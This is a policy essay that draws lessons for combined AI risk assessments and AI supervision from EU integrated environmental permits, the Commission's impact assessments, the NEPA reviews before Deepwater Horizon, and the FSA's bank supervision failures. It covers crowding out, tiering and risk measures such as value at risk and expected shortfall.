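Neither a DPIA nor a FRIA aims to find catastrophic risks, so a combined version can omit them and still do its job. But a manager could mistake 64 completed pages for proof that someone has checked everything. The city would answer the Catalan form's opening questions the same way whether or not the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. In both cases, the agent uses personal data and AI and affects people's rights, and the model's other capabilities don't change whether ranking welfare claims is a banned practice.

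A careful assessor might record such an attack under the right to life. The gravity, exposure and effort would all be very high, but the assessor would have to guess the probability, and a guess of "low" could reduce the overall rating to the middle of the scale. Rating each right separately doesn't prevent this, because the guess lowers the rating within a single right.

The experience with DPIAs is still relevant to a combined assessment that includes catastrophic risks. DPIAs have had to consider rights other than data protection since the GDPR began to apply in 2018. If Mantelero is right that assessors have paid those rights little attention, then legally requiring a document to cover a risk isn't enough to get it assessed properly. Loss of human control, which is covered by far less law than discrimination, would probably get even less attention from privacy staff filling in a form.

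The neglect could have at least two causes. Assessors may run out of time after dealing with the duties that authorities check, as the theory of crowding out predicts. Or they may have the time but not know how to assess discrimination, because they trained in data protection. Reserving hours for the neglected risk would help in the first case. In the second, the same person would spend more time on a subject they don't understand, so the organisation would need to bring in someone else.

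## What integrated environmental assessment gained and lost

Environmental authorities were combining assessments long before anyone had to assess an AI system, and researchers have checked some of the results. Lee (2004), in *Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice in Integrated Assessment*, uses "horizontal integration" for assessing economic, environmental and social effects together, and "vertical integration" for linking assessments made at successive stages, from a national plan down to a single project. Pollution permits, the European Commission's policy assessments and sustainability assessment are broadly horizontal, while the reviews that preceded the Deepwater Horizon oil spill were vertical.

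### One permit for air, water and land

A coal-fired power station can wash the sulphur out of its smoke with limestone and water, which reduces the acid reaching the air but leaves dirty water and solid waste. If one authority regulates air and another regulates water, both can do their jobs while the pollution moves from air to water. To prevent this, the EU's Directive 96/61 of 1996 required large factories, power stations and intensive farms to hold a permit covering air, water and land together.

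The operator describes all its emissions in one application. The authority then sets limits based on the "best available techniques", the most effective pollution-prevention methods that the industry can reasonably afford. The directive combined the permits but let countries keep several authorities, provided these fully coordinated the procedure and the conditions.

Styles, O'Brien and Jones (2009) measured the results in Ireland's pharmaceutical industry. They combined emissions to air and water from 27 plants into a single index and asked 20 industry representatives how much of the improvement came from the permits. Pollution fell by 40% between 2001 and 2007. It was 45% lower than it would have been if the plants had made the same products without any improvement. Styles and colleagues attributed 20 of those 45 percentage points to regulation and 25 to ordinary business changes.

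The index covers both air and water, so moving pollution from one to the other would not automatically have counted as progress. But the estimate of how much of the improvement came from regulation and how much from business changes depends on opinions from the industry, which Styles and colleagues describe as compliant and not necessarily typical. They also had no comparison group of plants with equally strict separate permits, so strict limits may explain the improvement better than integration does.

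Elsewhere in the EU, many authorities set emission limits weaker than the best available techniques could achieve. The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 therefore made the achievable levels binding, with exceptions where the cost would be disproportionate. The Commission evaluated the directive in 2020 and found substantial reductions in emissions to air but less clear benefits for water, soil and the efficient use of resources.

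The permit still sets a separate limit for each important pollutant, so a factory can't make up for too much sulphur in the air by discharging cleaner water. The EU also kept a separate law, the Seveso Directive, for major industrial accidents. An operator could attach its Seveso safety report to the permit application, but still had to write the report under that directive's rules. A similar approach to AI would share one description of the system across assessments, but keep a separate limit for each risk and a separate assessment of catastrophes.

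A separate accident law doesn't guarantee safety. In 2001 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse and killed 31 people, even though the Seveso rules covered the factory. The EU later extended the rules to more kinds of ammonium nitrate.

### The European Commission's single assessment of new policies

The Commission used to have separate procedures for examining how its proposals would affect business, the environment and other interests. In 2003 it began replacing them with one integrated impact assessment covering economic, environmental and social effects. According to EPHA (2024), a public health organisation, the Commission promoted this as "a thorough and balanced appraisal of all impacts".

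#### The first year

*Sustainable Development in the European Commission's Integrated Impact Assessments for 2003* (Wilkinson, Fergusson and colleagues, 2004), written for the British environment ministry, covers the first year of these assessments. The Commission had selected 43 of its 580 planned proposals for a full assessment and had finished 21 of the assessments by April 2004. Wilkinson and colleagues reviewed the published assessments, examined eight in detail and interviewed officials and campaigners.

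Fifteen of the assessments concerned proposals relevant to all three kinds of effect, but only about a third of these covered all three. Economic effects received the most attention and social effects the least. In the 33-page assessment of REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, more than 14 pages dealt with economic effects and only four with the environment and health together. The Commission's enterprise department had ordered ten studies of the costs to industry. Lee and Kirkpatrick (2006) also found unequal coverage in a sample of six reports.

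The Commission's guidelines listed 10 categories of economic effect, 13 of environmental effect and 15 of social effect, yet officials still wrote most about economics. Adding headings to a combined AI form may likewise do little to increase the attention given to a neglected risk.

Measurement explains part of the imbalance. Officials could estimate a company's testing costs fairly soon, while the health benefits of safer chemicals would come later and reach people who might never know they had benefited. This fits the theory that assessors put more effort into what others can check.

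The interests of the department writing the assessment also mattered. Wilkinson and colleagues found more environmental detail in proposals from the environment department. The assessment of tobacco subsidies treated the problem mainly as one of growers' livelihoods in Greece and Italy, and did not explicitly examine how reform might reduce smoking. Franz and Kirkpatrick (2007), cited in Pope (2013), similarly found that many departments concentrated on economic issues and gave less attention to environmental and social ones. If a privacy office writes a combined AI assessment, its view of the problem may affect the result as much as its shortage of time.

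Few officials had the means to correct this. Three people in the Commission's central secretariat steered the whole system, which had no formal procedure for checking quality. Outside groups had unequal influence. After the REACH assessment came out, industry associations obtained an agreement for further studies, mainly of costs, with industry paying for most of the work. Environmental groups complained that the Commission had never ordered extra studies when an assessment neglected the environment.

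#### Later evaluations

The Commission then hired a consultancy, The Evaluation Partnership, to evaluate the system. For its *Evaluation of the Commission's Impact Assessment System* (2007), the consultancy screened more than 150 reports from June 2003 to September 2006, examined 20 in depth and held over 100 interviews.

| What the reports identified | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| At least one economic effect | 86% |
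| At least one social effect | 87% |
| At least one environmental effect | 55% |
| Effects of all three kinds | 53% |
| No effects at all | 9% |

These figures look better than those for the first year, but they measure something different. The evaluators counted a type of effect as covered if a report identified even one example, however briefly. They also counted effects on public administration as social, which they admit probably raised the social figure. On the other hand, many of the proposals, such as rules on shareholders' rights, had no significant environmental effect to report.

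The Evaluation Partnership found no case of severe imbalance, although officials quantified economic effects far more often than other effects. Some reports were padded. One mentioned the environmental effects of border equipment such as patrol boats, apparently to show that it had covered the environment. The evaluators thought it better to state plainly when a proposal has no significant effect of a given kind. For the same reason, an AI assessor should be able to keep a section short rather than invent a risk to fill it.

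Joining the assessments also gave politicians a sounder basis for discussing the choice where a report set the costs of several options beside their social and environmental benefits. Thirteen of the 20 assessments examined in depth had some influence on the proposal. But the evaluators found no clear evidence that the system revealed conflicts between different EU policies, and each report still covered its own proposal in isolation.

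In *Comparing the Content of Regulatory Impact Assessments*, Fritsch, Radaelli and Schrefler (2013) coded 296 European Commission impact assessments and 477 British ones from 2005 to 2010. Consultation and economic analysis became broader over the period, and the Commission seemed to pay more attention to social and environmental effects than Britain did. In *Two decades of Better Regulation in the EU Commission*, Schout and Schwieter (2018) call its ability to produce integrated assessments a "remarkable achievement", given how fragmented the Commission was in the 1990s.

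None of these studies compares the combined assessments with separate ones of the same proposals, so they can't show whether merging caused the early imbalance. Freie Universität Berlin's *Other European Research on IA*, which describes a project that began in 2006, notes that no comprehensive study had yet tested whether integration helps neglected goals or creates a bias. Separate assessment also had problems. Lee reports that most early environmental assessments of individual projects were unsatisfactory, often because assessors had applied simple methods badly.

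### The dispute over sustainability assessment

A sustainability assessment evaluates environmental, social and economic effects together to determine whether a plan or project will do lasting good, while a conventional environmental assessment focuses on environmental damage.

Scrase and Sheate (2002) distinguished 14 meanings of "integration" in environmental policy. They warned that the word's appeal could hide a shift in values, because bringing environmental concerns into economic decisions is different from bringing economic aims into environmental assessment. Morrison-Saunders and Fischer (2006) were sceptical of integration for a related reason. Governments introduced environmental assessment because decision-makers already took economic arguments seriously and tended to overlook nature. If the assessment also includes the case for jobs and growth, decision-makers may find it easier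 to accept environmental harm in exchange for economic gains.

The Gorgon gas project in Western Australia shows how this can happen. The developers wanted to build a processing plant on Barrow Island, a strictly protected nature reserve, and prepared a joint review of the environmental, social and economic effects. The state's environmental authority advised against using the island, but in 2003 the government agreed in principle, with conditions that included money for conservation elsewhere.

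Supporters of sustainability assessment can answer that ministers make such trades anyway, often in private after the environmental assessment is over, and that a joint review at least makes them public. The Gorgon case partly supports this argument, but the public could see what the government had traded mainly because the environmental authority had published its own advice without weighing it against the economic benefits.

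#### Gibson's trade-off rules

Robert Gibson, a Canadian specialist in environmental assessment, accepted that sustainability assessments need protection against bad trades. With colleagues, he proposed six rules in *Sustainability Assessment* (2005):

- The decision should bring the greatest net gain for sustainability, rather than merely limit the damage.
- Anyone who proposes a trade-off has to justify it.
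- Nobody may accept a significant harm in any important area unless every alternative would cause a worse one.
- Nobody may push a significant harm onto future generations unless the alternative would push a worse one onto them.
- The decision-maker must explain each trade-off openly, with reasons specific to the case.
- The people affected must be able to take part in the decision.

Suppose a developer wants to release the welfare agent early to save public money, although a test suggests that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. If an assessor averaged the benefits and harms, the savings might outweigh the test result. Under Gibson's third rule, the savings alone could not justify an early release. The developer would have to show that every alternative, including a delay, would cause greater harm.

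Gibson's rule is more flexible than a fixed limit for each risk because it allows a serious harm when all the options are bad. That flexibility is useful, but someone must decide which harms are significant and which of two unlike harms is worse. A developer assessing its own system could weaken the rule through both decisions.

A Canadian review panel applied similar reasoning in 2007 to the proposed Kemess North copper and gold mine in British Columbia. The mine would have operated for about 11 years, but its waste would have needed managing for several thousand years. The panel considered the burden on future generations separately from the economic benefits and advised against the mine. The governments accepted its advice.

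A limit can also come from a law outside the assessment. The Commission's 2003 assessment of recovery plans for hake and lobster was only nine pages long and did not follow most of the guidelines. It still treated the return of fish stocks to safe levels as non-negotiable, because an existing regulation required plans for stocks that had fallen too low.

### The reviews before the Deepwater Horizon spill

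On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* describes the resulting oil spill as the worst in American history. The oil company BP had leased the seabed and was finishing an exploratory well called Macondo.

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), US agencies must consider environmental effects before they approve a project. An agency prepares an environmental impact statement when the effects may be significant, or a shorter environmental assessment to find out whether they are. It can use a "categorical exclusion" for a type of activity that normally has no significant effects. Agencies can also use "tiering", in which a later review relies on a broader earlier one instead of repeating it.

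The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010) reconstructs the reviews for Macondo. The Council is the White House office that oversees NEPA. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which leased the seabed and approved the drilling, worked in four stages:

1. In April 2007 it completed an impact statement for the national five-year leasing programme.
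2. In the same month it completed another for 11 lease sales in the Gulf.
3. In October 2007 it wrote a shorter assessment of the sale that included BP's area, and found no new significant effects.
4. In 2009 and 2010 it used categorical exclusions to approve BP's exploration plan and drilling permits.

BP submitted its last permit application on 15 April 2010. MMS approved it the same day, five days before the explosion.

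#### The spill that MMS considered and the spill that happened

In its 2007 statement on the Gulf lease sales, MMS called spills of more than 1,000 barrels and more than 10,000 barrels "low-probability events". It also estimated a 69% to 86% chance of at least one spill of 1,000 barrels or more in the central Gulf over 40 years. Both descriptions can be right, because a small chance of a spill at each well can add up to a large one across thousands of wells. MMS expected oil from deep water to break down before it reached the shore and to have a "minimal" effect on wildlife.

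| Spill | Amount of oil | Use in the environmental reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Larger category in the Gulf statement | More than 10,000 barrels | Effects and probability |
| BP's worst case for its exploration | 162,000 barrels a day | None |
| Spill that BP said it could handle | 300,000 barrels a day | None |
| Ixtoc I, a Mexican well, 1979 | 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months | Effects only |
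| Macondo, 2010 | About 3.2 million barrels over 87 days | Happened later |

The Macondo figure is the amount that a federal court found in 2015 had entered the Gulf, about 320 times the threshold of the larger category. That category had no upper limit, so it technically included the Macondo spill, just as the top score of 5 on a severity scale can cover a disaster of any size. But a reader who saw "more than 10,000 barrels" would have had little reason to picture millions.

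MMS had better information. While its environmental reviewers were checking the exploration plan, another section compared BP's worst-case spill with BP's ability to clean it up. The worst-case figure never reached the environmental reviews. Having one authority did not ensure that its two teams shared this information, so a single AI regulator might not solve that problem either.

MMS discussed the effects of the Ixtoc I spill but left it out of its probability estimates because it had happened outside US waters. Even at the lower daily rate, the well had released about 2.7 million barrels into the same gulf, so counting only American spills removed the most relevant example. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by counting only incidents that involved its own models.

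#### How the later reviews relied on the earlier ones

In a 2000 study of deepwater drilling, MMS warned that stopping a blowout, an uncontrolled release from a well, could take up to 120 days, and it recommended more research. Several studies followed, but MMS did not cite them in the later reviews that the Council examined. The 2000 study also proposed evaluating certain measures to prevent and contain spills, but those measures did not appear in the later documents.

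The categorical exclusions dated from 1981 and 1986, before deepwater drilling became common. Companies had drilled only about 330 deepwater wells by 1986, compared with 3,754 by 2010. One exclusion did not apply to "relatively untested deepwater", but MMS used it for BP's plan. MMS also had only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, which left little time for a new analysis.

Wilkinson and colleagues describe the opposite problem in the Commission's assessment of European transport routes. Officials did not examine the effects of a controversial route through Bulgaria's Kresna Gorge, an area of great natural value, and left local damage to later assessments. In the Gulf, later reviewers assumed that earlier ones had dealt with spills. If both happen in the same series of assessments, nobody examines the danger in detail.

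The Council considers tiering acceptable if later reviewers receive the relevant findings and check that they still apply. It did not judge whether each MMS review was adequate, and its report does not show that better reviews would have prevented the explosion. Better reviews might still have led MMS to ask how BP would stop a deepwater leak that lasted for months.

Within months, MMS's successor required companies to submit blowout and worst-case scenarios with their plans. Oil & Gas Journal's *DOI curbs use of CXs offshore in wake of CEQ report* reported that the Interior Department also restricted categorical exclusions offshore and planned a new environmental analysis of the Gulf.

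### The US rules on worst cases

From 1978, the Council's regulations contained a worst-case rule. If an agency lacked important information about a possible harm and couldn't reasonably obtain it, the agency had to describe the worst case and indicate how likely it was. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), an appeals court applied the rule to a planned oil port in Texas and held that the Army Corps of Engineers had to consider a supertanker losing its entire cargo in Galveston Bay.

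Critics objected that an agency could always imagine something worse. In 1986 the Council replaced the rule with a procedure for missing information. An agency had to obtain the information if it was essential to the choice and the cost was not exorbitant. Otherwise it had to:

1. state that the information was missing;
2. explain why it mattered;
3. summarise the credible scientific evidence;
4. evaluate the possible effects with methods that scientists generally accept.

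The procedure covered catastrophic effects "even if their probability of occurrence is low". The analysis had to rest on credible scientific evidence, not pure conjecture. The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley* (1989).

This is a sensible middle course between ignoring improbable disasters and analysing imaginary ones. It applied when MMS reviewed the Gulf leases, and Ixtoc I was credible evidence that a very large spill could happen. But MMS relied on the American spill record, concluded that a catastrophic spill was not "reasonably foreseeable", and never analysed the effects of one. California's SB 53 likewise limits catastrophic risk to what is "foreseeable and material", so an AI developer could make the same argument.

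The 1986 rule survived in substance until 2025. That January, President Trump ordered the Council to propose withdrawing its NEPA regulations, and the withdrawal took effect on 11 April. NEPA itself still requires agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, but it has no specific provision on improbable catastrophes. Whether an agency must analyse one now depends on its own procedures and on how the courts interpret the Act. In May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of their reviews, which makes it harder to challenge an agency for leaving out an improbable disaster.

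Congress had already put a time limit on some tiering. Since 2023, an agency that relies on a broad review more than five years old has had to check that the review's analysis and assumptions are still valid. It has to recheck a newer review only if there are substantial new circumstances or information. The Gulf statement was three years old when Macondo exploded, so the time limit alone would not have forced MMS to reconsider it.

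### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The closest parallel is that one assessment relies on another's conclusions. The city has to rely on the developer's assessment of the model, much as MMS relied on its 2007 statements when it approved the well. The EU Code carries a similar risk because it exempts models from independent evaluation if they are no more dangerous than one that has already passed. If capabilities grow gradually, developers could stretch this exemption as MMS stretched an exclusion that predated most deepwater drilling. Five years would be far too long for an AI assessment, and the Code's usual six-monthly update for the most capable models is better.

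The Commission's experience applies less directly. Its officials often weighed a proposal's economic cost against its environmental benefits, and industry had money at stake. DPIAs, FRIAs and frontier safety assessments are all meant to identify harm, so assessors have less reason to trade one concern against another. The pressure to release a product remains, but it affects all three.

Oil engineers also had far better evidence than AI assessors do. MMS could count blowouts, which averaged seven per 1,000 wells started, and BP could estimate how fast oil might escape. MMS still went wrong, even though it had a relevant precedent and a worst-case figure in its files. An AI assessor may have neither, and so has more reason to write down which assumptions could be wrong.

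Outsiders could read the main American impact statements and criticise them before the leases went ahead. The Council still found the chain of documents confusing and recommended keeping each one public for as long as later decisions relied on it. The city has no such access to the developer's Model Report, so it can't check whether the report's assumptions fit how the welfare office uses the model.

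## What financial supervision learned about single regulators and single risk figures

Environmental authorities mostly merged documents and procedures. Some countries went further in finance and made one supervisor responsible for very different risks. Banks and supervisors also tried to sum up many risks in a single figure. The banking crisis that began in 2007 exposed weaknesses in both approaches.

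### One supervisor for customers and for bank failures

Financial supervisors have two main jobs. Conduct supervision protects customers, for example from a salesperson who talks a pensioner into an unsuitable investment. Prudential supervision checks that a firm is sound, which for a bank means having enough capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and enough liquidity (cash and easily sold assets to repay depositors who want their money back).

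The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) oversaw both how banks, insurers and investment firms treated their customers and whether the firms were financially sound. One team, and sometimes one person, checked a bank's sales practices as well as its capital. Mis-selling is easy to spot, because customers complain and the paperwork shows what the bank sold them. A large bank's failure is much rarer and does far more harm, and supervisors may see few signs of it during a long boom.

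#### The Northern Rock audit

In September 2007 the mortgage lender Northern Rock ran short of cash and needed emergency loans from the Bank of England. Eighteen months earlier, an FSA panel had decided that the bank deserved the lightest supervision. The panel lengthened the gap between major reviews of the bank from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008).

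The FSA's internal auditors examined its supervision of the bank and found four main failings. 4NI's *FSA Admits 'Failings' Over Northern Rock* (2008) reports that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers about weaknesses in its business model, and that senior staff had not checked the supervisors' work properly. These were failures to carry out the FSA's approach, so they are weak evidence that work on customers had crowded out work on soundness. The FSA's board still supported the approach itself (Mondo Visione, *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*). The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*).

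#### The Turner Review

*The Turner Review* (2009), by Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, examined the FSA's approach as well as its execution. It concluded that, with hindsight, the FSA had focused too much on conduct when supervising banks. Turner saw advantages in combining conduct and prudential supervision. A bank that pushes loans on people who can't repay them harms both its customers and itself, and a supervisor responsible for both areas is better placed to notice the connection. But he warned that conduct "may crowd out prudential, particularly in good economic times".

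The FSA did attend to soundness in insurance, where it greatly strengthened its prudential rules between 2002 and 2004 after the troubles of the life insurer Equitable Life. An authority with both jobs could therefore take soundness seriously when a recent failure had made the danger visible, but no large British bank had failed recently.

#### Counting the board's agenda

Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) failed in October 2008, and the government put £45.5 billion into it to prevent its collapse. For the FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), a review team counted the items on the soundness of banks in the FSA board's records from January 2006 to July 2007.

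| Items before the FSA's board | Total | On bank soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Major topics discussed | 61 | 1 |
| Items in the chief executive's report | 110 | 1 |
| Items from the director responsible for large retail banks | 229 | 5 |

That makes seven entries out of 400, or less than 2%. Three of the five in the last row concerned European rule-making. The other two covered the roles of the British and Dutch regulators in rival bids by Barclays and an RBS-led group for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, rather than the danger to the buyer. RBS's group won, although all RBS had received from ABN AMRO in April 2007 was "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information. The takeover played a significant part in RBS's failure.

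In November 2005, the six topics that the board's risk committee considered in detail included natural disasters, terrorist attacks and avian flu, alongside small firms and the mis-selling of pensions. The failure of a large bank was not among them. Reserving time for unlikely events is therefore not enough if the people setting the agenda choose the wrong ones.

Under an initiative called Treating Customers Fairly, firms had to produce extensive documents showing that they did so, and supervisors had to review the documents and visit the firms. The FSA found that this took up much of the RBS team's time just as prudential risks were growing quickly. The team was already small. In 2005 the FSA's chairman had reassured the prime minister that only six people supervised HSBC, and the RBS team was about the same size.

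Supervisors' attention also shifted within prudential work. The FSA's specialists spent much of 2006 and 2007 checking the models that banks had built for Basel II, a new set of international capital rules. The FSA gave low priority to liquidity, which had no international numerical standard. Yet a shortage of cash was central to the trouble at both Northern Rock and RBS. This fits the theory of competing tasks, since supervisors worked most on what they could check against a standard. It also suggests that separating conduct from soundness would have solved only part of the problem.

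#### Other reasons for the neglect

The count has limits. It doesn't show how long the board spent on each agenda item, and the minutes were brief. Some board members recalled informal discussions of banking risks that the minutes don't record. The review team also had no comparable UK prudential authority whose agenda it could count.

Like many regulators and investors, the board believed that financial innovation had made banks safer. Politicians also wanted gentle supervision. Gordon Brown, then finance minister, promised in 2005 "not just a light touch but a limited touch". A purely prudential supervisor might have been just as relaxed, although it could not have diverted time from supervising banks' safety to mis-selling.

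### Why the UK divided the work in 2013

In 2009 the FSA's board agreed that, if the FSA survived, it should have one sub-board for conduct and another for soundness. The government elected in 2010 chose to break up the FSA instead. In April 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority, under the Bank of England, took over supervising the soundness of banks, insurers and large investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority took over supervising conduct, along with the soundness of many smaller firms.

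In his foreword to the RBS report, Turner argued that a body concerned only with soundness would stay focused on it "even when most of the world assumes" that the risks are low. His argument is about the next boom, so it can't be tested in the years right after a crisis, when everyone worries about banks.

The reform also dealt with a gap between authorities. Before the crisis, the Bank of England studied the economy and the FSA studied individual firms, but neither took full responsibility for risks that build up across the financial system. *The Turner Review* recounts that Paul Tucker of the Bank of England called this "underlap". The UK gave that responsibility to a new Financial Policy Committee at the Bank. The UK had therefore run into problems both when one regulator had too much to do and when a risk fell between two authorities.

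Recent plans for consolidation have not reversed the split. In March 2025 the British government announced that it would merge the Payment Systems Regulator into the Financial Conduct Authority, which leaves the prudential authority separate. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed giving the EU's markets authority direct supervision of crypto companies and the most important trading venues and clearing houses. This would combine similar work now done by national supervisors, so there is less risk of one job crowding out another than in a merger of two different jobs.

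### Whether countries with one supervisor did worse

In *The economic crisis*, Masciandaro, Vega Pansini and Quintyn (2013) measured how far 102 countries had consolidated financial supervision. They examined whether consolidation was associated with "macroeconomic resilience", meaning how well each economy withstood the crisis of 2008 and 2009.

Their consolidation index adapts the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market:

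H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here, s is each authority's share of the supervision of banking, securities and insurance. If one authority supervises all three sectors, H is 1. If three authorities supervise one sector each, every share is a third and H is about 0.33.

Countries with more consolidated supervision were less resilient, while the central bank's share of supervision made no significant difference. The first result is weaker support for dividing supervision than it first appears, because the same study found that countries with better-governed (more independent and accountable) supervisors were also less resilient. Todesco's *Financial Supervision and Central Banking* adds that the quality of public sector governance and financial liberalisation also had negative effects.

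In *The Evolution of Financial Supervision* (Masciandaro and Quintyn, 2013), 11 of the 15 countries with the best governance scores suffered severely in the crisis. In the top five, banks that failed or needed government help held between 20% and 80% of the banking sector's assets. A likely explanation is that rich countries with large, open financial systems had both modern supervisors and the most exposure to the crisis. Good governance is unlikely to have weakened their economies.

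The measure of resilience reflects much more than supervision. A country with sound banks could still suffer a deep recession because its foreign customers stopped buying. The index also counts how many authorities share supervision of the three sectors, but it doesn't record whether an authority oversees both conduct and soundness. The study therefore can't show whether the FSA's combination of the two was a mistake.

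#### Divided supervision in the United States

The United States had many financial supervisors and also had a severe crisis. A unit of American International Group (AIG), a large insurer, promised to compensate investors if mortgage-backed securities defaulted. State regulators supervised AIG's insurance companies, while the federal Office of Thrift Supervision was responsible for the whole group because AIG also owned a savings bank. Nobody made sure the group could pay if many of its promises fell due together, and in September 2008 it needed an $85 billion emergency loan from the central bank.

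*The Turner Review* cites AIG as a clear example of what can go wrong when several authorities divide prudential supervision. Gaps can open between them, and companies can arrange their business to fall under the most lenient one. The review found the arguments for combining the prudential supervision of banks, insurers and other firms very strong, with "no apparent counter-arguments".

Extra staff did not make the United States any better than the UK at preventing bank failures either. More than 30 examiners from one federal agency alone worked on site at a bank the size of Citibank.

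#### Countries that did well

Canada had one prudential supervisor for banks and insurers, and its banks came through the crisis comparatively well. *The Turner Review* points to strict mortgage rules and a limit on bank borrowing as possible reasons. Masciandaro and Quintyn relay another explanation, that the supervisor had a strong culture and was independent in practice, although its formal independence did not rank among the highest. Canada also left the protection of bank customers to a different agency, so its success is better evidence for combining prudential supervision across industries than for the FSA's model.

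Splitting conduct and soundness supervision between two regulators does not guarantee that banks will stay sound. Australia and the Netherlands had both made this split before the 2008 financial crisis. Australian banks did well, but the Dutch government had to rescue several large financial groups. Early judgments about which countries succeeded can also be wrong. *The Turner Review* counted Spain among the successes in 2009, but Spain needed European loans to rescue its banks three years later.

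#### Who should supervise AI

The evidence favours merging supervisors who look for similar dangers with similar skills, and protecting the time of those who look for rare dangers. It doesn't show that every risk needs its own authority. The EU's AI Office, which supervises both the welfare agent and its model, could give its specialists in catastrophic risk a separate management board, much as the FSA planned to do for soundness. It could also repeat the FSA's count of agenda items every year, so that it would learn before a disaster if its managers were discussing dangerous capabilities in only seven of 400.

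Masciandaro and Quintyn also warn that a supervisor who discovers a serious problem may keep quiet and hope it surfaces under a successor, because it reflects badly on earlier supervision. They want one body to watch individual firms and another to watch the whole system, so that each can check the other. An AI authority that had accepted a developer's safety case could have the same reason to keep quiet when new tests contradicted it.

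### How a single figure can miss a large loss

The FSA rated each bank's risk by multiplying impact by probability, much as the assessor multiplied severity by likelihood in the combined AI assessment. RBS's impact rating was high throughout. But the FSA rated none of the largest British banks "High" for probability until May 2008, eight months after Northern Rock received emergency loans.

The FSA also rewarded banks it considered cooperative and well run by supervising them more lightly, which it called a "regulatory dividend". RBS received one in 2006 and again in 2007. The FSA's favourable judgement of a bank thus reduced the checks that might have shown the judgement to be wrong.

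#### Value at risk

Banks used a more mathematical figure for the investments they trade. Value at risk is the loss that a bank should not exceed with a stated probability, such as 99%, over a stated period. If L is the loss and α the probability, it is the smallest amount ℓ for which

P(L > ℓ) ≤ 1 − α

Suppose an investment has a 0.5% chance of losing €1 billion and otherwise loses nothing. To calculate value at risk at the 99% level, a bank leaves out the worst outcomes, up to a total probability of 1%. The €1 billion loss falls within that 1%, so the value at risk is zero. It would still be zero if the possible loss were €100 billion.

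A trader whose limit is set in value at risk could get around the limit by insuring others against unlikely events, the kind of business that ruined AIG. The trader would collect premiums every year, and the reported risk would stay at zero as long as a payout was unlikely enough.

Adding the figures up can also understate the total risk. Suppose three trading desks each hold an investment like this one, and the losses are independent. Each desk reports a 99% value at risk of zero. But the chance that at least one of them loses €1 billion is 1 − 0.995³, or about 1.5%. Because that is more than 1%, the bank's 99% value at risk is €1 billion, even though the desks' figures add up to zero.

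#### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases. At the 97.5% level, a bank averages the worst 2.5% of outcomes:

ES = (1/0.025) × the losses in the worst 2.5% of outcomes, each weighted by its probability

In the example, the €1 billion loss accounts for 0.5 of those 2.5 percentage points, and the other 2 points contain no loss. The average loss is therefore 0.5/2.5 × €1 billion, or €200 million. The three desks' combined expected shortfall is €600 million, the sum of their separate figures. A bank's total expected shortfall can be lower than that sum but never higher, so splitting a risk between desks can't hide it.

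The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on international banking rules, proposed in 2012 to replace value at risk with expected shortfall for traded investments, and adopted the change in 2016. The main reason was that value at risk does not measure how large losses beyond the cut-off could be. For losses that follow a bell curve, the two measures are almost the same: a 99% value at risk is about 2.33 standard deviations, and a 97.5% expected shortfall is about 2.34. The change therefore matters most where extreme losses are larger than a bell curve predicts. Some authorities, including the EU, have repeatedly postponed the new capital requirements.

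The committee judged expected shortfall better for setting capital but kept value at risk for checking banks' models, so supervisors use two risk figures for the same investments. A bank can count the days on which it lost more than its 99% value at risk, and it should expect two or three in 250 trading days. Expected shortfall is harder to check because it is an average of extreme losses, and a bank has few of them.

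#### What expected shortfall still hides

The table compares three invented risks, each with one possible loss.

| Possible loss | Probability | Expected loss | 99% value at risk | 97.5% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | 0.5% | €5 million | 0 | €200 million |
| €10 billion | 0.5% | €50 million | 0 | €2 billion |
| €100 billion | 0.005% | €5 million | 0 | €200 million |

Expected shortfall separates the first two risks, which value at risk can't do, but it gives the first and third the same figure. A bank with €20 billion in capital would survive the first loss and fail after the third, so its managers need to know the worst loss as well as the average.

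The third figure also depends on knowing that the probability is 0.005%. If it were 0.05%, the expected shortfall would be €2 billion. No bank has enough experience of such losses to tell the two probabilities apart.

The same applies to the bank-style measures that Enríquez prefers for AI. The catastrophe in the combined assessment, a 0.01% chance of a €100 billion loss, has a 99% value at risk of zero and a 97.5% expected shortfall of €400 million. Expected shortfall is the better measure here, but it is only as reliable as the guessed probability.

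### Why bank rules use several limits

Under Basel II, a bank needed capital in proportion to its risk-weighted assets. Each loan or investment counted for more or less than its face value, depending on how risky it seemed. Large banks could work out the weights with their own models, provided supervisors approved, and a bank the size of RBS could need more than a hundred. After the crisis, the Basel Committee could have tried only to improve the weights. It did tighten the risk-weighted requirement, but it also added a leverage limit that ignores them:

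- Risk-weighted ratio = capital ÷ (each asset × its risk weight, added up)
- Leverage ratio = capital ÷ (all assets and some other commitments, without risk weights)

If a bank owns €100 billion of mortgage securities and its models give them an average risk weight of 10%, its risk-weighted assets are €10 billion. A capital requirement of 8% of that amount would let the bank operate with €0.8 billion of capital, which a 1% fall in the value of the securities would wipe out. A leverage limit of 3%, the international minimum, would require €3 billion regardless of the risk weights.

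The leverage limit would be a poor rule by itself. It requires the same capital for a safe government bond as for a loan to a struggling property developer, so a bank could swap its bonds for riskier loans and earn more. The risk-weighted ratio discourages that swap, while the leverage limit protects the bank if the weights are wrong. A bank has to meet both, so together they form a non-compensatory rule.

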